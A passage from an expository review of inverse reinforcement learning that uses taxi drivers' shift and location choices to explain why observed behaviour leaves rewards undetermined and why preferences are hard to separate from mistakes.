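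Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated two-player game on a four-square grid, where they knew the true rewards. Given both players' complete policies, they recovered most of the rewards, including the penalty when both players moved to the same square. When they had only a sample of the moves, their estimates explained the behaviour, but they acknowledge that these estimates might never match the true rewards.

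For thousands of drivers, a compromise is to assume a few types. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the adversarial method in this way. One neural network infers an agent's hidden type from its recorded path, and another estimates a reward for each type. Training could otherwise give every type the same reward, so the method also favours rewards that lead different types to behave differently enough for the first network to distinguish them.

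In three simulated models with two types of agent, the estimated rewards produced almost the same behaviour as the original rewards. Methods that assumed a single reward did much worse. In one model, agents were avoiding a virus, and the two types differed in how much they disliked social distancing.

However, the method keeps the mathematics simple by giving each type its own game and its own crowd. This suits separate populations, but taxi drivers of every type compete for the same passengers. In the example with 50 drivers of each type, those who dislike the second zone can avoid it without earning less only because the others are willing to work there. If each type had its own market, avoiding the zone would lower their pay.

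Chen and colleagues also report an experiment with New York taxi data, though only the passengers in it come from the records. They used one month of trips in part of Queens, divided into a grid of 100 cells, to work out where people wanted rides and where they were going. The data had no taxi identifiers, so the researchers couldn't follow any driver from one trip to the next. They guessed the cabs' starting positions from the first pickups of the day and assumed there were two types of driver. They say that most of the data falls in the chosen area, but their own summary places at least three quarters of the pickups further west.

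In the experiment, the new prices and policies raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4 per cent, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, compared with an earlier pricing model for New York, while the number of passengers served fell by less than 1 per cent. These results don't show whether New York has two types of driver or what either type wants. The raw Yokohama records do identify drivers, so a researcher could test whether types inferred from one month's searches predict where the same drivers look for passengers the next month.

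## What do choices leave undetermined even if every driver is rational?

A reward that reproduces the traffic in Yokohama or in a simulated crowd may not be the only one that does. More data would rule out some of the alternatives but not all of them. Suppose that every driver is perfectly rational, or noisily rational with a known amount of noise, and that the records go on for ever. The analyst then knows exactly how often each driver takes each action in each situation. Many rewards would still fit, and some of them predict different behaviour as soon as the city changes. (Real drivers also make mistakes of unknown kinds, which widens the range further.)

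### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh point out that watching the driver in other cities can't rule this out, because a zero reward fits whatever the driver does there too. Noise in the driver's choices helps rule it out, since a noisy driver with nothing to gain would pick every option equally often.

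Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change what a perfect maximiser does. Neither does adding a constant to the reward in every period, provided the driver receives it at home as well as at work. A positive constant received only at work would give the driver a reason to stay out longer.

It is harder to see why the next change makes no difference. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add its discounted change to the reward for each move:

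R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over a whole series of moves, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because the positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this potential shaping, and Φ the potential.

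Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, make decisions in half-hour steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. No real driver is that impatient, but the low value makes the effect of discounting easy to see. Ana cares only about money. Ben cares about money and also enjoys the drive out to the airport, is slightly bored in the queue there and dislikes leaving. His extra tastes come from a potential of 10 at the airport and 0 in town.

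| What the driver does for half an hour | Fares less fuel (all that Ana cares about) | Ben's extra taste | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for passengers in town | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Drive out to the airport | −5 | +9 | 4 |
| Wait in the queue | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Take a passenger back to town | 40 | −10 | 30 |

An hour in town is worth 15 + 0.9 × 15 = 28.5 to both of them. Going to the airport and bringing back a passenger is worth −5 + 0.9 × 40 = 31 to Ana and 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 to Ben, so both go. If they expect to wait half an hour in the queue, the trip is worth 27.4 to both, so both stay in town. No one could tell from a record of their shifts, however long, that Ben enjoys the drive and Ana doesn't.

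### How much one driver's choices leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisy driver. Rust's equations, rearranged, give the reward for taking action a in state s as

r(s, a) = σ ln P(a in s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The records give the probabilities P and the chances of reaching each next state s′, but not V, the value of being in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function chosen as V, exactly one reward produces the recorded behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the driver never goes.

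A model with n states and k actions has nk rewards to infer. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the records supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n rewards remain free. In the model that Buchholz and colleagues fitted to New York drivers, 1,200 states and two actions would give 2,400 rewards but only 1,200 independent probabilities. They avoided the problem by using a utility formula with only three numbers to estimate for each group of shifts.

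To pin down the reward, economists often set the reward for one action to zero in every state. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show that any other set of assumptions that pins down the reward is equivalent to fixing the rewards for one action in every state. Setting them to zero can be misleading. Suppose a driver lives in Queens, and finishing a shift there is worth $8 more to her than finishing in Manhattan. If the analyst sets the reward for going home to zero everywhere, it will look as if trips that end in Queens are worth an extra $8 to her and looking for passengers there is worth $8 less.

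### When does a new environment help?

Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which no observation can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which persists only because the analyst has seen one environment. In their setting, where rewards depend only on the state, representational ambiguity comes from the zero reward, rescaling and added constants. They illustrate experimental ambiguity with someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The person might also be attracted to another square, y, but less strongly. Moving the walls can reveal this if the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

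Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will could measure how much a person values each state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. Because one environment can test all the states at once, about thirty would be enough to measure the values of 1,200 states to within 1 per cent of the range from worst to best. The method can't be used on taxi drivers because nobody can offer them such gambles.

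Cao and colleagues ask what an analyst can learn from just two environments. If the reward is the same in both, the formula for r(s, a) must give the same answer in both:

σ ln P₁(a in s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ ln P₂(a in s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for every action in every state, and the unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the exact condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if a non-constant potential in one environment would change the reward in exactly the same way as a non-constant potential in the other.

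Ana and Ben would behave differently in a new environment where the airport turns back 15 per cent of cabs, which then spend the next half-hour looking for passengers in town. The trip is now worth about 27.6 to Ana, so she stays in town, which is worth 28.5. Ben still enjoys every drive out but suffers the unpleasant departure only 85 per cent of the time. The trip is worth about 29.0 to him, so he keeps going to the airport.

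This works only because Ben's pleasure comes from the drive. If he felt it only on getting into the queue, he would lose it when he was turned back, and he would behave like Ana again. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping of this kind, where the reward depends on where a move actually leads, leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities. So the theorem about two environments assumes that the reward depends on the action and not on its result.

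Comparing drivers with different discount factors could also, in principle, reveal the reward. This is of little use within a shift because a few hours' delay hardly matters, and Buchholz and colleagues assume no discounting there.

A fare rise for a single driver doesn't create a new environment, because it adds a known sum to each trip and doesn't change the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm that all the equivalent rewards then predict the same response, so observing that response can't help the analyst choose between them, though it can help measure the noise. A fare rise for the whole market is different because it also changes search times.

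Researchers can't learn how drivers decide when to stop work from a change in the lease fee, because the fee doesn't depend on hours. They can learn more from a new deadline for returning the cab. A collapse in demand is also more informative, because it makes searches for passengers longer and changes where drivers end up, but only if drivers' tastes stay the same. In Yokohama in April 2020, those tastes may have changed, because drivers not only had fewer passengers but also risked catching COVID-19 from them.

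Small changes are also of limited use. If the airport turned back only one cab in a hundred, the trip would be worth nine cents more to Ben than to Ana. With a noise scale of $2, if Ana made the trip half the time, Ben would make it about 51 per cent of the time.

### A deadline can look like tiredness

Even the right reward may give the wrong idea of what a driver wants if the analyst has left out a rule the driver must follow. Suppose an hour's work brings in $37. Carla leases a fleet cab from seven in the morning and has to return it by five. She dislikes an hour's work as much as losing $25, however long she has been out. Dev owns his cab. He dislikes an hour's work as much as losing $25 at first, but more than losing $37 after the tenth hour. Both start at seven and go home at five, so an analyst who doesn't know about Carla's deadline will conclude that her dislike of work rises as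 steeply as Dev's.

Different starting times would help tell Carla and Dev apart. If both started at nine, Carla would stop after eight hours and Dev after ten. But a driver who wants to be home for dinner would also stop at five, whatever the starting time. To distinguish that driver from Carla, the garage would have to let them keep their cabs until seven. Carla would then work two more hours and be $24 better off, while the other driver would still stop at five.

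The New York estimates seem to contain this confusion. Buchholz and colleagues estimate that the cost of working another hour on a day shift rises faster for fleet drivers, who face a five o'clock handover, than for owner-drivers. The difference is 19 per cent on weekdays and 59 per cent at weekends. Their model includes the hours worked but not the time of day, so it counts the effect of the deadline as part of the cost of working. Fréchette and colleagues avoid this by including a separate penalty for lateness.

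*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a constraint can be included in the reward as a penalty, but that modelling it separately matters when the reward has to work in a new task. If Carla's deadline were included in her reward as a penalty, the model would still predict that she goes home after ten hours even if the garage abolished the deadline.

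Scobee and Sastry's method can search for such rules only if the analyst knows the reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops that requirement by using behaviour from people who want different things but obey the same constraints. For taxis, this would mean comparing drivers from one garage. If they differ in stamina, earnings and where they live, yet all return just before five, a shared rule explains this better than a shared preference would.

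### Several equilibria, one set of records

Competition makes the problem harder because the records show how drivers respond to what the others actually do, not to what the others might have done. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) illustrate this in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a game about two hunters. The game also works for two taxi drivers who each choose between a north and a south cab stand. Passengers walk to a stand only if they expect to find cabs there, so the drivers do better at the same stand. In the records, both always wait at the north stand, which fits all three rewards in the table.

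| Reward | Both north | Alone at north | Alone at south | Both south | Other equilibria without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both south |
| False, version A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | None |
| False, version B | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | One driver at each stand |

The difference would matter if roadworks closed the north stand for a month. With the true reward, the drivers might stay at the south stand after the north one reopened, since neither would gain by being the only one to leave. With version A, they would certainly go back to the north stand.

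Freihaut and Ramponi describe the whole set of rewards that fit an observed equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The equilibrium shows only that no driver would gain by switching alone. It doesn't limit what drivers would earn if the others behaved differently, and the shaping ambiguity remains. Freihaut and Ramponi also calculate how much data would be enough to estimate this set, and the amount grows with the number of combinations of everyone's actions. Ten drivers each choosing between two stands give 1,024 combinations. Mean-field methods avoid this growth by assuming that drivers are affected only by how many others make each choice, not by which ones do.

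Noise makes the records more informative, because drivers sometimes try the other stand. If q is the chance that the other driver is at the north stand, then

σ ln( P(north) / P(south) ) = q × (gain from north if the other is there) + (1 − q) × (gain from north if the other is at south)

Under the true reward the two gains are 3 and −1. If one driver has a noise scale of 2 and the other a noise scale of 1, the first chooses the north stand about 78 per cent of the time and the second about 89 per cent. An analyst who knows the noise scales and assumes that both drivers have the same reward can solve two equations for the two gains, which rules out both false versions. But if the drivers were equally noisy, they would choose the north stand equally often and the two equations would be identical. If their rewards differed, each driver's choices would give only one equation for that driver's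 two gains. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, the methods for single drivers recover only a driver's reward averaged over what the others do.

They also say that noise leaves only one equilibrium, but as in mean-field games, this is true only if there is enough noise. With a noise scale of 0.25 for both drivers, the cab-stand game has one equilibrium in which both almost always choose north and another in which each chooses south about 97 per cent of the time.

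More recent papers look for conditions under which players' choices in a game would determine the reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives an exact condition for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but taxi drivers' interests are not so completely opposed. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the same person's behaviour in two different groups as behaviour in two environments. This approach might suit a driver who moves from the day shift to the night shift, but only if the driver's tastes are the same on both.

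*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that an analyst may need two kinds of variation to infer a player's rewards. Changes in how actions lead to future states remove the shaping ambiguity, and changes in rivals' behaviour reveal how the player's reward depends on them. If that dependence can take any form, neither kind of variation can replace the other. Even with two states and one rival with two options, the analyst needs two sets of transition probabilities and three patterns of rival behaviour. The analyst needs less variation if rivals affect a driver's reward in only a few ways.

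Liu and Lin also warn that meeting these conditions may achieve little. A rival who acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three environments can satisfy them, but the differences are too small to measure anything. Even in the easiest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. In their example of how Southwest affects American Airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 cases, so the data rarely show what American does without it. Even the most favourable estimate had a range of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. A taxi fleet whose behaviour barely changes from week to week would cause a similar problem.

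### Which predictions are safe?

An analyst may not need to know the true reward. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives the test: the data can settle a prediction only if all the equivalent rewards agree on it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when they agree for a single decision-maker who plans ahead. Applied to taxis, their results and Gao's look like this:

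| Use of the estimated reward | Do the equivalent rewards agree? |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in the same city under the same conditions | Yes |
| Predicting one driver's response to a known bonus | Yes |
| Predicting what one driver does if the city bans airport pickups | Yes |
| Predicting the effect of new travel times or longer searches | Generally not |
| Predicting the effect of making night work 10 per cent less unpleasant | Generally not |
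| Predicting what one driver would do with another's tastes | Generally not |
| Measuring how well off a driver is | Generally not |

The errors can be large. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of American farmers' decisions to plant crops. One model set some unknown costs to zero, and the other estimated them from land prices. Both predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when replanting became more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax.

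Advising a driver is risky for the same reason. A rational driver needs no advice in a familiar city, so advice is useful mainly when something has changed. When the airport begins to turn back 15 per cent of cabs, Ana should stay in town and Ben should keep going to the airport, but an adviser could not tell this from their past behaviour, which is identical.

Redesigning fares is riskier than the table suggests, because a new fare applies to every driver. If only one driver gets an extra $5 for each airport passenger, the trip is worth 35.5, whether that driver is Ana or Ben. But if every driver gets the $5, more of them will go to the airport. If the airport then turns back 30 per cent of cabs, the trip is worth 27.4 to Ana, who stays in town, and 30.1 to Ben, who still goes. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports the general result that, in games,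 the data may not settle even the effect of adding a known amount to everyone's rewards, because other players' reactions change each player's prospects much as new transition probabilities would. Predictions about New York's fares and medallions therefore depend on the assumed form of drivers' costs as well as on the trip records.

Statements about drivers' welfare are weaker still. Gao compares percentage changes in welfare to percentage changes in temperature, which depend on the scale used. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000 per cent in Celsius but 53 per cent in Fahrenheit. Similarly, adding a constant to the reward can raise a welfare level from 150 to 250, which turns a $2.50 gain from 1.7 per cent into 1 per cent. Dollar amounts are not always reliable either. Starting a shift at the head of the airport queue instead of in town would be worth about $24 to Ana and $14 to Ben.

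An analyst can still report a range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate the bounds that the data and some mild assumptions place on a prediction. Suppose the analyst assumes that a driver's taste for the airport lies between Ana's and Ben's. Without the $5 bonus, the trip is the better choice if the airport turns back fewer than 11 per cent of cabs, and staying in town is better if it turns back more than 19 per cent. Between those figures, the better choice depends on which of the equivalent rewards is true.

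## Can a driver's preferences be told apart from mistakes?

Ana, Ben and the other drivers in the last section always chose well, apart from a known amount of noise. Real drivers may not, in which case an analyst has to infer both what a driver wants and how the driver makes decisions based on those wants. For example, the earlier driver whose utility bends at $250 might earn $26 an hour on one day and $30 an hour on another.

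| | $26 day | $30 day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at $250 | 9.62 hours, $250 | 8.33 hours, $250 | 17.95 hours, $500 |
| Same driver without the bend | 8.29 hours, $215.56 | 9.57 hours, $286.99 | 17.86 hours, $502.55 |

This driver may really care about falling short of $250, perhaps because of a promise to bring that sum home every evening. Or the driver may want only money and rest, value every dollar equally, and misjudge the tradeoff while working, when a dollar below $250 seems more important than a dollar above it. Both explanations use the same utility function, which bends at $250, to account for the decision, so they predict the same hours at every wage.

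An adviser who thinks the driver's target matters and one who thinks it is a mistake would give opposite advice. After 8.29 hours on the $26 day, the first should encourage the driver to work another 80 minutes, and the second should send the driver home. On the $30 day, once the driver has earned $250, the first would send the driver home and the second would recommend another 74 minutes.

If the target is a mistake, the second adviser's plan brings in $2.55 more for about five minutes less work. Allowing for how tiring long days are, the gain is worth about $5 over the two days. If the target matters, the same plan leaves the driver about 9 units of utility worse off. If we assume that a unit of utility is worth a dollar in both cases, the adviser should be at least 64 per cent sure that the target is a mistake before recommending a change.

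### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can never provide that confidence by itself. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. With p for the planner, R for the reward and π for the policy,

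p(R) = π

They assume the analyst already knows the driver's whole policy, meaning what the driver would do in every possible situation, and they ask which pair (p, R) produced it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. In the last section, an airport that turned back some cabs made it possible to tell Ana from Ben, but only because both were known to choose well. A new environment can't help here, because the planner is unknown and the policy already covers every environment.

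Three extreme pairs fit any driver whatever.

| Planner | What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a helper acting on this reward might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing (the reward is always zero) | Follows a fixed routine regardless of the reward | Anything |
| Perfect | To do exactly what the driver does now (1 for the usual action, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the driver to the present routine |
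| Perfectly perverse | To avoid what the driver does now (−1 for the usual action, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Prevent whatever the driver normally does |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy followed. The indifferent and perfect planners have no regret under their own rewards, while the perverse planner loses 1 unit at every step. But a helper should aim for low regret under the driver's true reward. If the $250 driver really wants money and rest, the helper in the second row only preserves a mistake that costs the driver $5 over two days. The helpers in the other two rows might keep the driver out all night or off the road altogether.

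Suppose a helper must decide once whether the driver stops or continues, and knows only that each option is worth between −1 and 1. Whichever option it picks could be worth −1 while the other is worth 1, so its regret, the value lost by not picking the better option, could be 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this result. For any policy a helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

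A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to the 2017 theorem and that the main contribution was in what follows.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. They then argue as follows:

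1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy with a little extra code, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Each of the three extreme pairs can be written as a program for the policy plus a little extra code.
3. The extreme pairs are therefore among the simplest of all the pairs that fit.

With K for the length of the shortest program and c for the little extra code, this is

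K(extreme pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(any pair that fits) + 2c

How much code counts as "a little" depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, so the result holds only for languages in which these basic steps are short. A preference for simplicity still fails to identify the true pair if it penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

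We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a driver who wants money and rest, and mostly gets them, from one who hates both and keeps failing to avoid them. If we start with the correct planner and reward, negate the reward, and have the planner negate every reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

The last premise is that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of the driver's aims and errors, is considerably more complicated than the extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about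 what is rational, so an account of someone's errors also contains information about whoever wrote it. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for deriving a sensible pair from behaviour.

These arguments are weaker than the theorems. The NeurIPS reviewer called the complexity assumption strong, but found it convincing after further explanation. If the brain contains something like aims and a way of pursuing them, a sensible account of the behaviour could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of physics are complicated too, and people don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them.

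Even if this objection succeeds, a driver with reversed aims remains possible, because that result doesn't depend on the conjecture. One could exclude such drivers by assuming that people do more things right than wrong, but this would be assumed rather than observed. Excluding only the three extreme pairs wouldn't be enough, because an analyst could combine them, for instance by treating the driver as indifferent on weekdays and perfect at weekends.

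The comparison with physics also has a limit. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, describes a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and get the same answers. But two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead an AI system to do very different things when it tries to satisfy those preferences. A commenter on the post gives the example of people who have never tried heroin. They would probably want more if they tried it, so one model of human error would count their abstinence as a mistake.

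### More data and more computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an analyst who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem far from solved.

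Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a model, isn't enough to help someone do better than the $250 driver, because a perfectly accurate model of that driver would also stop at $250. A helper needs to know which parts of the driver's behaviour to keep and which to correct, and only a model of the driver's errors can show this. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He doubts that describing how people fall short of their aims would be any easier than describing everything they do.

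Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains, where people choose almost rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He mentions driving from one place to another, the subject of the Pittsburgh study of routes. The dispute over targets is partly about the broader question of how much of one's life to spend driving.

Evidence about how a person reasons might help tell their preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in with a strong hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. She makes the same move in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would reveal which aim she had. To study a real driver's reasoning this way, a researcher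 would need to know which brain activity represents money, tiredness or a target.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People judge each other's aims and errors all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about which aims are plausible and what counts as nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, with enough data, would separate preferences from mistakes. Several such assumptions might apply to taxi drivers.

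### Do mistakes disappear with experience?

One possible way to tell preferences from mistakes is to assume that people stop making mistakes about options they have tried. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) builds a theory of choice on this assumption and uses it to identify the preferences that matter for people's welfare. Drivers face much the same decision hundreds of times a year, so on this view an analyst should look at what experienced drivers do.

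Farber followed 17,076 drivers who were not in New York's 2009 records and started work later. Their labour supply elasticity was about 0.3 in their second week, 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year. On night shifts, it rose from about 0.15 in the first week to 0.8.

This could be because drivers learn, or because the less responsive ones leave. Farber found that less responsive drivers do leave sooner. Those who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 over the first 12 shifts for the groups who stayed longer. But drivers who went on to work more than 300 shifts started at only 0.23, so departures can't explain most of the rise to 0.7. The elasticity rose in much the same way when Farber excluded drivers who had worked 28 shifts or fewer. He concludes that drivers learn to make better use of good days.

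There is good evidence that drivers learn, but it doesn't show that they learn to give up a target. Farber found no negative elasticities even among beginners, so there is little sign that they started with a fixed target. They may instead learn to recognise a busy night early. If targets follow expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, a driver who forecasts better will set a higher target on busy nights and work longer, without caring any less about falling short. Drivers may also build up savings, in which case a bad day would matter less to them because their circumstances had changed, not because they had corrected an error.

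The drivers who soon quit taxi driving are just as hard to interpret. Some may have been bad at choosing their hours and earned too little to stay. Others may have had a second job or children to collect, which would dictate their hours and also make taxi driving a poor fit.

The same assumption can support the opposite conclusion about targets. Thakral and Tô found that new drivers responded no more strongly to recent earnings than experienced ones did. If experience removes mistakes, a response that persists among experienced drivers must be a preference, but experience removes only the mistakes that people notice. The $250 driver loses the equivalent of about $2.57 a day, or 1 per cent of the day's takings, and could easily work for years without noticing. Treating experienced drivers' choices as their true preferences therefore assumes that the mistakes are expensive enough to notice.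 Applying the result to beginners also assumes that they want the same things as experienced drivers.

### Asking the drivers

Asking drivers whether they have a target seems more direct. Tu, Khaloei and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers*, surveyed 200 drivers in the waiting area at Seattle's airport in 2021 and used the answers of 181. About 70 per cent said they usually tried to earn a certain amount a day, on average $221. A similar share said they tried to work a certain number of hours, on average nine. The researchers then described six imaginary situations to each driver and asked whether they would stop or continue working in each. For drivers with targets, the earnings and hours in these situations ranged from 40 to 160 per cent of those targets.

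Reaching the earnings target had no significant effect on whether drivers stopped. Hours mattered much more. Among drivers with both kinds of target, the odds of stopping rose about fivefold between 70 per cent of the hours target and the target itself, and nearly fivefold again by 130 per cent. This looks as much like increasing tiredness as like a target. In the smaller group with only an hours target, the odds rose steeply up to the target and much less after it, which fits a target better than tiredness.

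Most of these drivers said they had an earnings target but seemed to ignore it. They may have meant a minimum, since someone who tries to earn $221 needn't stop there. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect. For drivers with both targets, they are consistent with anything from a slight fall to an almost fivefold rise in the odds of stopping as earnings go from 70 per cent of the target to all of it. The situations were also imaginary, and many drivers were suspicious enough to ask whether the interviewers worked for Uber or Lyft.

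An analyst who relies on people's reports has to assume that they know their aims and state them honestly. When reports and choices conflict, the analyst also needs a rule about which to trust. A driver who says he aims for $250 a day but keeps working after he has earned it may be breaking a resolution, or may never have meant the figure as a reason to stop.

Letting people reconsider their choices is a better test than asking them a single question. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people a financial incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many changed the choice to fit the rule. An adviser could similarly show the $250 driver the table at the start of this section. The driver would be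 treating the target as a mistake if they then decided to work longer on good days and less on bad ones, but not if they still wanted $250 every evening.

Under this test, the driver's calm judgement takes precedence over the decision made at the end of a shift. That is reasonable if the driver understands the figures, but such judgements can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. The $250 driver might accept the new plan if the adviser mentions the extra $2.55, but reject it if the adviser mentions going home $34 short on the bad day.

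A driver may really feel disappointed at falling short of the target, and it would then be sensible to want to avoid that. This is an objection to another possible rule, drawn from psychology, that loss aversion is always an error and the target is therefore a mistake. Experiments can show that people feel losses more keenly than gains, but they can't establish whether people should.

### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

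Economists have disagreed about how to assess people's welfare when their choices may be mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, think behaviour can reveal errors as well as aims, given some mild assumptions. They first look for choices that amount to bets, because these reveal what a person believes. They compare those beliefs with the actual probabilities and then look for one theory of the person's errors and preferences that works in as many situations as possible.

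For example, someone who has just seen six heads in a row might accept worse odds to bet on tails. It is far more plausible that they mistakenly think tails is due than that they enjoy betting on tails after heads. Suppose the same person, after six heads, asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and does the reverse after six tails. Once we know about the mistake, we can infer that they prefer blueberries, because they ask for them on the outcome they think is more likely.

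This approach could help if the $250 driver goes home early on good days because they expect business to slow down. Let E be the event that the next hour brings in less than $20. The driver names a number q between 0 and 1, and a computer then draws a number r at random from the same range.

- If r is below q, the driver wins $1 with probability 1 − r if E happens, and otherwise nothing.
- If r is at or above q, the driver wins $1 with probability r if E does not happen, and otherwise nothing.

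If the driver thinks E has probability b, the first bet wins with probability b(1 − r) and the second with probability (1 − b)r. The first is better exactly when r is below b, so the driver should name q = b. If the driver names 0.6 and such hours turn out that badly only one time in five, the driver is too pessimistic. It might then be enough to correct the forecast, without judging whether the target is reasonable.

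Kőszegi and Rabin warn that bets on an event E fail to reveal a person's beliefs if a dollar is worth more to that person when E happens. This is a serious problem for a driver with an income target, because a bad hour may leave them below it, where an extra dollar counts for more. To avoid this problem, the researcher would have to ask the driver, on a day off, about somebody else's shift. If the driver's forecasts are accurate, the bets reveal no error, and whether the target is a preference or a mistake remains open.

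Sometimes it is clear that a person has made a mistake but not which mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin's example is a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without an anaesthetic but asks for one during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is right, or she may lack the self-control to do what she really wants, in which case her earlier choice is right. Similarly, a driver may plan in the morning to work nine and a half hours but go home after eight, either because the day was more tiring than expected or because the driver gave in to temptation. An adviser who confuses the two will recommend the wrong shift, since eight hours is right in the first case and nine and a half in the second.

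Even if people are perfectly rational, their choices may not reveal what is good for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show this for people whose feelings depend on which options they had as well as on what they chose. Suppose a driver would be happiest if the garage made everyone return by five, but never chooses such a garage because doing so would feel weak. That driver's choices look exactly like those of someone who enjoys being free to stay out. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* adds that a theory in which people make mistakes can be matched by one in which they are fully rational and behave the same way. The two theories can agree about what is good for people or reach opposite conclusions.

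This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it troubles Kőszegi and Rabin less. Kőszegi and Rabin see no reason to prohibit assumptions about error, since all economists who draw conclusions about welfare make assumptions that choices can't test. They would choose the theory that makes psychological sense and applies most widely. That works well for coin tosses, where hardly anyone would defend the rational alternative. The $250 target is harder because both explanations make psychological sense.

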